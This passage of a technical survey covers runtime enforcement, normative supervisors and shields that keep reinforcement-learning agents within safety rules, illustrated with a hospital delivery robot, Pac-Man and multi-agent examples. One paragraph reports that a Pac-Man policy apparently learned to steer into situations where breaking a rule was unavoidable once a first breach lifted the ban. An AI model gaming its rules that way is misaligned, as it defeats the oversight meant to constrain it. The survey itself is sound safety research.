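An enforcer that can only block events can uphold some safety properties but not others. For example, it can uphold a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure, by watching for failures, counting clock ticks and refusing logins until the time has passed. It can't uphold a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the rule is still intact, but the fourth tick breaks it, and the enforcer can't stop the clock even by shutting down the system. For an enforcer to uphold a rule, every violation must become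 irreparable at an event the enforcer can prevent, and the enforcer must be able to compute its decision each time.

The hospital's distance rule fails this condition because a visitor can break it by stepping up to a parked robot. The hospital should instead restrict only the robot's own movement, with the rule "the robot never drives to within one metre of a person". A second rule can state what the robot must do when somebody else moves within that distance.

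What an enforcer can prevent also depends on which actuators it controls. An enforcer that controls only the wheel motors can observe the parcel tray extending towards a patient, but it can't stop the tray.

Software can sometimes detect these problems in a set of rules before anyone installs it. Basin and colleagues show that a program can decide whether a rule is enforceable if a finite automaton can describe the rule, although this may take a lot of computation. For some richer rule languages, no program can decide this in every case. Ray proves a similar limit for a simpler check, whether a rule can ever block anything. No program can do this check in every case if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. A program can do it for a restricted language whose counters only go up, which is enough to express caps and quotas.

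### Deadlines

A deadline turns an obligation into a safety property. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum" is a safety property, but "nobody waits forever" is not. Similarly, the hospital can replace "deliver every parcel eventually" with "deliver every parcel within 30 minutes", and a breach can then be visible in a log.

If a rule requires an action by a deadline, an enforcer that can only block actions cannot uphold it, because the rule is broken when time runs out. The enforcer must be able to carry out the required action itself and start early enough to finish in time. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* describes monitors for industrial controllers that an attacker may have corrupted. The monitors suppress wrong commands and issue the right one when a controller fails to do so. *RoboSafe* similarly inserts a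 missing step, such as turning off the stove.

Suppose the robot must clear a fire doorway within 10 seconds of an alarm, and its fallback controller needs 4 seconds to reverse out. If the robot is still in the doorway after 6 seconds, the enforcer must take over. The manoeuvre succeeds only if the way behind the robot is free, so any guarantee depends on the assumption that people keep it clear. To enforce the 30-minute rule, the fallback controller would have to find the ward and hand over the parcel. That would make it a second delivery system, probably too complicated to be the simple, trusted component that the Simplex design requires.

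The doorway rule can also conflict with the distance rule. If a nurse is standing just behind the robot, it can't reverse out without coming within a metre of her.

### Exceptions, conflicts and duties after a breach

Deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, has a notation for such cases. $O(p)$ means that $p$ is obligatory. A prohibition of $p$ is an obligation to avoid it, $O(\neg p)$, and $p$ is weakly permitted if it is not prohibited. A strong permission is an explicit exception, such as a rule that the robot may approach a nurse who is loading it.

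In defeasible deontic logic, a rule can hold by default but be overridden by an exception or a higher-ranked rule. The hospital could rank the distance rule above the doorway rule, so the robot waits for the nurse to move. The hospital has to choose the ranking, since the logic applies whichever one it is given.

Some duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only after another duty has been broken. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it isn't full, ought to place an order. A robot needs such duties because it can't prevent every breach.

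Many enforcement tools for learning agents take their rules in temporal logic, which describes runs directly. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, investigated which obligations can be translated into it. "Whenever $q$ holds, $p$ is obligatory" becomes

$$G(q\rightarrow p),$$

where $G$ means "always". Exceptions go into the condition $q$. Their algorithm examines every combination of facts, finds those in which an obligation is broken, and forbids them. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of facts, but the algorithm runs only once, before training.

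Translating rules into a formula does not preserve contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once the agent has broken a main duty. If the formula requires full obedience, the agent may never break the main duty, so the follow-up duty never applies. If the formula accepts the follow-up duty as compensation, the agent no longer has to obey the main duty. A standard example in this literature is "do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently". A formula that accepts compensation allows the agent to kill any number of times, provided it kills gently each time.

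Neufeld and her co-authors illustrate both outcomes with a game in which a merchant collects goods in a forest. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas but, if it enters one, must negotiate by giving its goods to the bandits. If the merchant must obey fully, it can't leave home, because every route passes through a dangerous area. If it can compensate for entering by giving up its goods, its best route runs through both dangerous areas, including one it could avoid. An enforcer called a normative supervisor, which reasons in deontic logic, produced the intended behaviour. The researchers chose the routes for the translated rules by hand instead of running an enforcement tool, so the comparison shows the logical problem but doesn't measure how the tools perform.

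The hospital can avoid the problem by writing its two rules in terms of the robot's own actions: "never drive to within a metre of a person" and "brake whenever a person is within a metre". Both can be expressed in temporal logic. The braking rule is still needed because a visitor can come within a metre of the robot while it is obeying the driving rule.

### A normative supervisor for Pac-Man

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) introduced the supervisor and tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player collects food in a maze and avoids two ghosts. After the player eats a power pellet, the ghosts are scared for a while, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. The researchers trained a policy to maximise the score and then added the rule "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts".

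The policy doesn't have an action called "eat". It can only move in four directions or stop. The supervisor therefore uses additional rules that say what counts as what, for example that moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is close enough to end up in the same square. At each step it proceeds as follows:

1. It translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into logical facts.
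2. A theorem prover derives which moves the rules forbid.
3. The policy picks the move with the highest expected score from those that remain.
4. If no moves remain, the supervisor scores each possible move by the number of rules applied minus the number defeated, and the policy chooses among the moves with the best score.

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), the researchers ran 1,000 games with each set of rules. These are the results for the policy that had learned to hunt ghosts:

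| Rules | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1.74 | 1,608 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 0.043 | 1,210 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 0 blue, 0.79 orange | 1,344 |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 0 | 28 |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | 0 | −175 |

Enforcing the ban on eating ghosts prevented nearly all breaches and hardly changed the share of games won. The remaining breaches happened when Pac-Man was trapped, nearly always between two scared ghosts, and every action risked eating one. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it lets Pac-Man walk into these traps, much as an enforcer without foresight lets the robot get too close to brake in time.

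The researchers used the supervisor's logs to find where such traps occur and wrote rules that keep Pac-Man away from them. In an early test of the blue-ghost rule, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games without the extra rules and none with them. With a better-trained policy, it ate none in 1,000 games either way, so these tests don't show that the extra rules helped. When a wider ban put the power pellets off limits, Pac-Man was trapped more often and sometimes stood still because the policy's preferred direction was blocked. Banning the areas around the pellets made winning impossible, because they contain food that Pac-Man needs to win.

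The step that chooses the lesser evil has two weaknesses for a robot. It counts rules without weighing them, so bumping into a patient could count the same as blocking a notice board. It is also slow when a breach is unavoidable and the enforcer has to compare forbidden moves. That comparison took 45.6 milliseconds on average and sometimes as long as 114, against an average of 1.1 for an ordinary decision. The delivery robot has 50 milliseconds between commands, so the longest comparisons would not finish in time.

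In another test, a first breach lifted the ban for the rest of the game. Pac-Man broke the rule 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the permanent ban. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards taught the policy to get into situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. The increase from 43 breaches to 55 is small enough to be chance, but any agent that continues to learn runs this risk. Neufeld and colleagues also added a duty to stand still if eating a ghost is unavoidable. In the one trapped position they describe, the supervisor then recommended only "stop".

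*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the supervisor with a different logic. One of its rules forbids Pac-Man from stopping where a scared ghost could walk into him. Standing still can therefore break a rule too, as it can when a robot stands in a fire doorway.

### Reasons and priorities in GRACE

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture with three modules. A Moral Module determines which types of action are permissible, such as "report a risk of harm". A Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, chooses a concrete action. A Guard then blocks that action if it doesn't belong to a permissible type.

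The Moral Module stores reasons and priorities between them. In the main example, a patient tells an AI therapist that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The only stored reason that applies is to protect private data, including his location, so the therapist does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the danger, and the module adds a duty to report, with priority over privacy. In the next case, the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene. The module has no priority between his wish and the duty to report, so it permits following either one, and the Decision-Making Module chooses. If it chooses to report and dials a number that isn't an emergency line, the Guard can block the call.

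This differs from the Pac-Man supervisor, which counts rules when it can't satisfy them all. Leaving the choice to the agent has a drawback if the agent is a learned policy, because its reward then determines how the conflict is resolved. If the hospital hasn't ranked the doorway and distance rules, the robot might do whatever gets the parcel delivered sooner. The Guard must also classify whether a pair of wheel speeds counts as "keep your distance", and Jahn and colleagues accept that such checks may only be probabilistic. They mention two proof-of-concept programs, one of them for reinforcement learning, but report no measurements and leave the evaluation for later.

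### Preventing a breach and punishing it

The supervisor can also penalise the learner for breaches during training, as in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022). In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) train agents to minimise penalties for violations. Their case studies include exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations.

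Penalties can teach an agent to look ahead. A Pac-Man policy penalized for eating ghosts may learn to avoid places where it gets trapped, while a check of only the next move can't steer it away from them. But a penalty comes after the breach, so it doesn't help a person the robot has already hit. An enforcer could have protected that person by making the breach impossible.

Punishing a breach doesn't require the power to prevent it, but the breach must be certain. A breach of "Deliver every parcel eventually" is never certain, because an undelivered parcel could still arrive later, so a penalty for non-delivery needs a deadline. With a deadline, the hospital can penalise late deliveries in training, although no enforcer can prevent the deadline from passing.

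## Safe continuation and shields

A moving robot needs room to stop, so an enforcer that brakes only when a person is within one metre acts too late. How much room the robot needs depends on its speed and on any delay. Suppose it is driving at 2 metres per second towards a seated patient, the enforcer and brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, and the robot then slows by 2 metres per second every second. To stop, it needs

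$$2\times 0.1+\frac{2^2}{2\times 2}=0.2+1.0=1.2\ \text{metres}.$$

To keep the rule, it has to start braking at least 2.2 metres away.

Raising the threshold to 2.2 metres would make the robot stop even when it is moving at 0.2 metres per second and needs only 3 centimetres to halt. And 2.2 metres is still too little if the person is walking towards the robot. The enforcer should instead test whether the robot has a safe continuation after the action, meaning some way of acting that obeys the rule from then on, whatever the people nearby do.

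Stopping or doing nothing is not always a safe continuation. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. At a level of 3 litres, even closing the valve is unsafe, because the tank could be empty three seconds later. Their enforcer therefore keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. It also prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres.

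### Computing the safe set on a small grid

The states with a safe continuation make up the safe set. Game theorists call it the winning region because they treat the problem as a game against an environment that tries to force a rule violation.

Suppose the robot is driving along a corridor towards a visitor. The model records the number of free squares before the one-metre line around the visitor and the robot's speed, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step. At each step, the robot speeds up by one, keeps its speed or slows down by one, then moves at the resulting speed. The visitor then stands still or moves one square towards the robot. A state is bad if the robot is moving inside the line. The rule covers only the robot's own driving, so a stationary robot never breaks it.

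The computation works backwards from the bad states:

1. Mark all the bad states.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the robot does, the visitor has a move that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

Round 1 marks the state where the robot is at speed 2 with one square left. Its best option is to brake to speed 1, but after it moves one square and the visitor takes a step, it is inside the line and still moving. Round 2 marks the state at speed 3 with four squares left, because if the robot brakes to speed 2 and the visitor steps forward, the robot ends up in the state marked in round 1. Round 3 adds no new states.

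| Speed | Inside the line | 0 squares left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | bad | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | bad | round 1 | round 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | bad | round 1 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | round 2 | safe |

The robot has not yet broken the rule in any of the seven states marked in rounds 1 and 2, so an enforcer that checks only whether the next state breaks the rule would let the robot enter all of them.

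In symbols, let $W_0$ be the states that are not bad and $\text{Post}(s,a)$ the states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$. Each round computes

$$W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\ \exists a\ \ \text{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W_k\}.$$

The sets can only shrink, so in a finite model the process ends, and the final set is the safe set. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this takes time proportional to the size of the model.

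This method treats unlikely moves by the visitor the same as likely ones. If the model allowed the visitor to run three squares per step, many more states would be unsafe. Shields that accept a small risk use probabilities instead.

### From a rule in temporal logic to a combined model

The distance rule can be checked one state at a time. Other rules depend on what happened earlier, such as "After visiting the isolation ward, disinfect before entering any other ward". In temporal logic, this rule is

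$$G\big(\textit{isolation}\rightarrow(\neg\textit{other ward}\ \ W\ \ \textit{disinfect})\big),$$

where $W$, "weak until", means that the robot stays out of other wards until it disinfects, or forever if it never does.

Software can translate a safety property written in this logic into an automaton, a machine that changes state in response to events. Here the automaton has three states: clear, contaminated and broken. Visiting the isolation ward moves it from clear to contaminated, and disinfecting returns it to clear. Entering another ward while contaminated moves it to broken, where it stays.

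The designer then pairs each state of the automaton with each state of the robot's model. On a map with 500 squares, this gives 1,000 pairs in which the rule is intact. The robot can enter ward 3 without breaking the rule when the automaton's state is "clear", but not when it is "contaminated". Because the pairs include the relevant history, the backward computation works as before. For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues obtained a combined model with 602 states.

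The result protects only against breaches of the rule. If the door of the isolation ward locked behind the robot, the shield would still let it in, because staying there forever breaks no safety property. Designers can also have a shield keep the agent out of states from which it can't finish its task, such as having too little battery. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that the agent will then reach its goal only under further assumptions, for example that it keeps trying every permitted action from time to time.

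### Permitted lists and replaced actions

A shield computed from such a model permits an action only if every state that could follow lies in the safe set. In the corridor example, a robot moving at speed 2 with five squares left may brake or keep its speed, but it may not speed up. With three squares left, it may only brake.

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses one. At the door of the forbidden waiting room, the list would leave out "forward", so the policy could not keep proposing it 20 times a second. But the learning algorithm must be able to use such a list.

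A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it isn't permitted. This works with any learning algorithm, and with a finished policy that was trained without a shield. The designer has to choose the replacement. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes three options: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the permitted action that the agent values most. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first permitted one.

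### What a fallback controller must satisfy

A fixed replacement action is safe only if the shield would permit it in every state where it might be needed. "Close the valve" fails this test in the water tank, and "stop" fails it for a robot that must clear a fire doorway.

A fallback controller can steer the robot for many steps, so it can do more than a fixed action. It needs a region of states from which it can obey the rule indefinitely. Before each action, the enforcer predicts the next state and allows the action only if that state lies in the region. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over while the robot is still inside the region. For a delivery robot whose fallback controller brakes in a straight line, the region must allow for the response delay, the braking distance and the visitor's approach. The robot must also be able to stay where it stops without breaking the rule.

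In model-predictive shielding, the enforcer makes this check during operation by simulating the fallback controller for a fixed number of steps. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, note that this method assumes deterministic surroundings. That assumption does not hold around hospital visitors.

Relying on one fallback controller also makes the enforcer less permissive. If the robot could avoid a visitor by turning into a side corridor, but its fallback controller could only brake, the enforcer would intervene at distances where turning would still be safe. A shield computed from all the robot's actions would let it continue.

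If someone pushes the robot or a sensor reading is wrong, the robot may end up outside the safe set, where no action is guaranteed to satisfy the rule. Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield then permits only the actions with the lowest risk, which is sensible but no longer guarantees safety.

### The guarantee and its conditions

If the robot starts in the safe set and takes only permitted actions, it never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, regardless of what its policy has learned. This is because every permitted action from a state in the set leads to another state in the set, whatever the surroundings do. Every state in the set also has at least one permitted action, so the shield never blocks all of the robot's actions.

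Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks only the actions it must. For each blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the model and in which the action could lead to a breach, whatever the agent did afterwards. A shield that permitted the action would therefore not be safe in every environment the model allows.

Several conditions have to hold:

- The model must include everything the surroundings can do. In the corridor example, a visitor on a scooter who covers two squares per step would invalidate the guarantee.
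- The shield must identify the current state correctly. It can't protect a person whom the vision system has classified as a pillar.
- Every command must pass through the shield, and the shield must decide in time.

The first condition matters in the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues because, if the surroundings do something the model rules out, the shield permits every action from then on. The combined model enters what they call a paradise state, which counts as a permanent win for the agent. This is reasonable in the proof, because the guarantee covers only surroundings that fit the model. A real robot needs a separate response to observations that contradict the model, such as handing control to the fallback controller.

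### The 2018 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues presented their shields in 2018, and much of the later work builds on them. They tested the shields on five small tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Learning result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Don't hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds | The shielded learner reached the top score; an unshielded one with large penalties did not |
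| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | Don't hit walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only a shielded learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrected choices found the best path |
| Simulated car driving around a block | Don't hit walls | 2 seconds | The shielded car learned faster and never crashed; the unshielded one was still crashing at the end |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without divers while there is enough oxygen | Not reported | Similar scores with and without a shield |
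| Water tank | Don't overflow, run dry or switch the valve too often | Under 1 second | Both learners found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |

The shields for the two grids used exact models of the environment. Shielded agents broke no rules there, which confirms that the method works as designed but gives little evidence of how well a shield would work if its model were slightly wrong. The learning results are more informative because they don't follow from the proof. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every task and often learned faster.

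Later demonstrations with a hostile opponent support the same conclusion. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated drone delivers packages, protected by a shield designed on the assumption that a second drone is trying to hit it. The unshielded learner eventually learned to avoid collisions, but the shielded one never had any and needed only a fraction of the training. In Pranger and Könighofer's similar test on a grid, the unshielded learner never found an effective way to avoid its pursuer. Both results are averages over five runs. The agents with shields had less to learn because the shield handled the hardest part of each task, avoiding the opponent.

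### The cost of computing a shield

The backward computation is fast for a given model, but models grow quickly. On a map with 500 squares, the positions of the robot and one visitor give 250,000 combinations. With three visitors there are 62.5 billion, before the model includes anyone's speed.

Designers can reduce the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect the rule, such as the parcel's destination. They can also split it into linked parts and compute the shield for those parts in parallel, as Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) do in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*. They report that this is faster and the shield is no less effective, even though the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

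Sources differ on the scale that shields can handle. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions environments with billions of states but says that real applications may need far more. In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer wrote that their tool was limited to small state spaces because it stores every state of the model individually. Both may be true, since a designer can compute a shield from a reduced model that is much smaller than the environment.

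Their tool connects the shield computation to the standard Python interface for reinforcement learning, so a user can add a shield to a training program with a few lines of code. It also generates models for a collection of grid worlds, but for a hospital, someone would still have to write the model and a function that translates the robot's observations into the model's states.

### Looking ahead during operation

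A robot visits only a small fraction of the states in its model, so a shield can save computation by checking only those the robot might reach soon. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, proposed running these checks between decisions. For example, while a robot drives along a corridor, the shield analyses the routes it could take from the next junction. The shield considers how the other agents might move over a limited number of steps and blocks any route that is too risky compared with the safest one.

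The extended account, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), tests the idea on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, in which each player steers a growing snake that must not collide. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took about 3 seconds in the worst case, and looking close to 30 steps ahead took more than 10 seconds on average. An earlier team had needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a similar problem, looking only 10 steps ahead. After training, the shielded agent won 96 out of 100 games, and the unshielded agent won 54 out of 100.

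This approach lacks two strengths of a shield computed in advance. The agent can reach a state in which every option is dangerous, because the shield only checks a limited distance ahead. The computing time also has no upper bound, so the agent may reach the junction before the shield has finished. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where the agent has an alternative, such as waiting.

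The delivery robot could use this method to choose routes. A 20-metre corridor at 1 metre per second gives the shield 20 seconds, and the robot can usually wait at a junction. It would not work for wheel commands, which are 50 milliseconds apart and must continue while the robot is moving.

### Several robots in one building

Suppose the hospital buys a second robot, and the two meet at opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. Each can enter or wait, and the only unsafe combination is both entering. A central shield could permit the other three combinations, but it would need a model of both robots and constant communication with them. If each robot instead has its own shield that permits only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, neither can ever enter.

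*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an abstract version of this problem and solves it by giving each agent an obligation that its shield enforces. The first robot's shield can safely let it enter if the second robot's shield makes the second robot wait.

In some cases, separate shields can't exist without such obligations. Brorholt and colleagues describe a line of cars, each of which must stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the car in front. A car can't prevent the car behind from hitting it, and after a collision it stands still and can no longer control its distance from the car ahead. So even a car that drives perfectly can't guarantee that it will follow this rule.

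The solution resembles how human drivers rely on the car behind to keep its distance. The rearmost car's shield guarantees that it will not hit the car ahead. The shield of the car ahead relies on this guarantee and adds its own, and so on to the front of the line. This order prevents circular reasoning, in which the guarantees of two shields depend on each other.

Separate shields are also much faster to compute. For three cars, two of them controlled by agents, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they cut the maximum distance from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For ten cars and the full distance, the separate shields took only 6.5 seconds, because all the cars could use copies of the same shield.

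They also trained the ten cars with a standard learning method that penalised collisions but used no shield. Its best policy scored better than the shielded cars on the goal of driving close together, but only by driving at a risk of crashing.

An ordered chain doesn't work when agents depend on each other. Adalat and colleagues handle these cases by checking all the obligations at once. Their software computes a safe set for all the agents together and gives each agent a list of permitted actions. Any combination of choices from these lists keeps the group in the safe set. The agents can then stay safe without communicating, as long as each can work out its own list from what it observes.

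In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without obligations, the runner's shield must keep it out of the doorways, because either door could close behind it. If the other two are obliged to stay on their plates, the runner can go through. In a simulated warehouse, an empty robot must not keep blocking one that is carrying a requested shelf. Separate shields can't enforce this rule, because whether the way clears depends on what both robots do in the same step.

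Adalat and colleagues tested six tasks. In three of them, no separate shields could enforce the chosen rule without obligations. In the other three, obligations improved the agents' rewards and brought them close to those of a centrally controlled team. To find suitable obligations in the largest tasks, the software tried up to 12,001 combinations and certified at most 390 as safe.

These guarantees hold only while every agent runs its own shield. If a cleaning robot from another supplier uses the same corridor, the hospital has to treat it as part of the environment, like the visitors, and the shields must allow for anything it might do.

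## Rules that allow a small risk

A classical shield blocks any action that might make a breach unavoidable, even if the chance is one in a million. Suppose the hospital floor is sometimes wet, and the wheels can slip far enough to carry the robot within a metre of someone it is passing. If the model includes the slip, the shield blocks every route past a person, because each could lead to a breach. If the designer leaves the slip out, the robot can pass people, but the guarantee holds only on a dry floor.

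In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a grid of 15 squares with slippery patches and a pit. A classical shield allowed only 2 per cent of the actions chosen by an agent that had learned to maximise reward and ignore safety.

The hospital could instead accept a small risk and write the rule as a limit on probability,

$$\Pr(\text{breach during a delivery})\le\nu,$$

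with $\nu$ set at, say, 1 per cent. As with the budget of a constrained MDP, no single delivery can break this rule. The limit applies to a tree of possible deliveries, which branches wherever chance decides what happens next. The enforcer sees only one path through that tree.

### Judging one action at a time

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, judge each action by the lowest risk that the agent can still achieve after taking it. Let $\text{val}(a)$ be the probability of a breach within the next ten steps if the agent takes action $a$ and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits $a$ if

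$$\delta\cdot\text{val}(a)\ \le\ \min_{a'}\text{val}(a').$$

The designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At 1, only the safest actions pass. At 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, and at 0 every action passes. Because the test compares each action with the safest one available, the agent always has at least one permitted action, even when every option is dangerous.

The researchers counted how opponents moved in small arenas and used the counts to build a model that gave the probabilities. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, the learner won 84 per cent of its training games with the shield and 4 per cent without it. In a much larger maze with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding it. In a simulated warehouse, the success rate rose from 16 to 71 per cent when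 the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit.

A test of this kind doesn't limit the risk of a whole delivery. Suppose the robot passes ten doorways, far enough apart that the shield considers only one at a time. Creeping past a doorway carries a 0.1 per cent risk of a breach, and driving past at normal speed carries 0.2 per cent. With $\delta=0.5$, the shield permits both. A robot that creeps past all ten has a total risk just under 1 per cent, so it meets the hospital's limit. A robot that drives past all ten has a total risk of

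$$1-0.998^{10}\approx 1.98\ \text{per cent},$$

although the shield has approved every move.

Jansen and colleagues warned that a series of bad choices could still break the rule with high probability. They considered a stricter test that would assume the worst later choices instead of the best, but noted that it might leave the agent with no permitted action.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defends the local approach with a thought experiment. An agent must keep its risk over four steps to at most 0.1, which it does if it takes a risky action B no more than once. A shield could permit B only if the agent hasn't taken it before, but the paper argues that such shields are hard to compute and restrict an agent for dangers it has already escaped. It argues instead for permitting B whenever the agent could still keep the risk from that point onwards within the limit by acting cautiously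 afterwards. The paper accepts that an agent may then take B at every step and exceed the limit.

Both positions have some merit. A person behind the next door faces the same danger regardless of how the robot passed the last one. But if the hospital has promised a limit on risk for the whole delivery, earlier risks count toward that limit even if they caused no harm. Local shields remain in use for practical reasons. For example, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable.

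Allowing some risk can help an agent learn. In the article's windy drone-delivery task, shields with a risk limit of 0.03 or 0.05 over 20 steps let the drone fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. A limit of zero forced it to fly all the way around the buildings. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with the small limits than with a limit of zero or no shield.

### Dividing the limit in advance

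A designer can prevent the total from exceeding the limit by giving each step its own allowance. In the method of Goodall and Belardinelli, the learned policy may act at step $t$ only if the remaining risk would stay within an allowance $\epsilon_t$ were a safe backup policy to take over afterwards. If the backup policy meets the limit $\epsilon$ from the start and

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\epsilon_t\le\epsilon,$$

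the whole run meets it too. The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

The disadvantage is that someone has to decide how to divide the limit. In a run with no fixed end, the allowances must shrink towards zero, so the robot has to become ever more cautious. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles a related problem, a budget for total cost, by recalculating the threshold for each action from the remaining budget and time.

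### Why no shield can do both

A fixed division may block a policy that would have met the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which every shield that guarantees the limit also blocks some policy whose total risk is within it.

Their proof needs only five states, which, adapted to the robot, are a lift, the left side, the right side, a safe ending and a breach. The lift lets the robot out on the left or the right with equal probability, and a visitor is standing on each side. The robot can then wait, which is certainly safe, or push on, which certainly breaks the one-metre rule. The risk limit is 0.5, which is higher than any hospital would choose but keeps the arithmetic simple.

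| Policy | Probability of a breach | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wait on both sides | 0 | Yes |
| Push on only on the left | 0.5 | Yes |
| Push on only on the right | 0.5 | Yes |
| Push on on both sides | 1 | No |

Suppose the robot comes out on the left and proposes to push on. If the shield blocks the move, it interferes with the safe policy of pushing on only from the left. If the shield allows the move, it must block the same move on the right, or it would let through the unsafe policy of pushing on from either side. But blocking the move on the right interferes with the safe policy of pushing on only from the right.

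The correct decision in the left branch depends on what the policy would have done in the right branch, which the shield never observes. This problem disappears when the risk limit is zero, because no branch may use any risk and the shield can evaluate each one separately. Classical shields can therefore offer both guarantees.

An agent can avoid the problem by telling the shield how it intends to use the limit. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a risk budget $y$. With each action $a$, the agent declares a budget $v(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might follow. The shield accepts the declaration only if the average is covered,

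$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\le y,$$

and no state receives less than the lowest risk achievable from it. In the lift, an agent with a budget of 0.5 could assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right. It may then push on if it comes out on the left, but must wait on the right. Another agent could do the reverse.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield of this type admits every safe policy and no others, even when transition probabilities are uncertain. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the shield receives budgets as well as actions. The policy has to produce those budgets, so the shield can't simply be added to a finished policy that outputs only wheel speeds.

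### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Without declared budgets, a shield needs some assumption about the branches it doesn't see. Heck and colleagues describe three possibilities.

The optimistic shield assumes that the policy behaves as safely as possible on every other branch. It keeps a running total of the extra risk along the observed path:

$$\text{incurred risk}=\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_{k+1})-V_{\min}(s_k)\big).$$

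Here $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of reaching this point, $V_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable risk, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable risk after the proposed choice $d_{k+1}$. The shield intervenes once the total exceeds the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable risk at the start. If the robot is on the left and pushes on, the total is $0.5\times(1-0)=0.5$, which is just allowed. The same calculation allows it to push on when it is on the right. The optimistic shield never blocks a safe policy, but it also allows the policy that is certain to cause a breach.

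The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on every other branch. It permits a risk only after the agent has been cautious enough to keep even that worst case within the limit. In the lift example, it blocks the agent from pushing on on either side. The shield guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but it is stricter than necessary.

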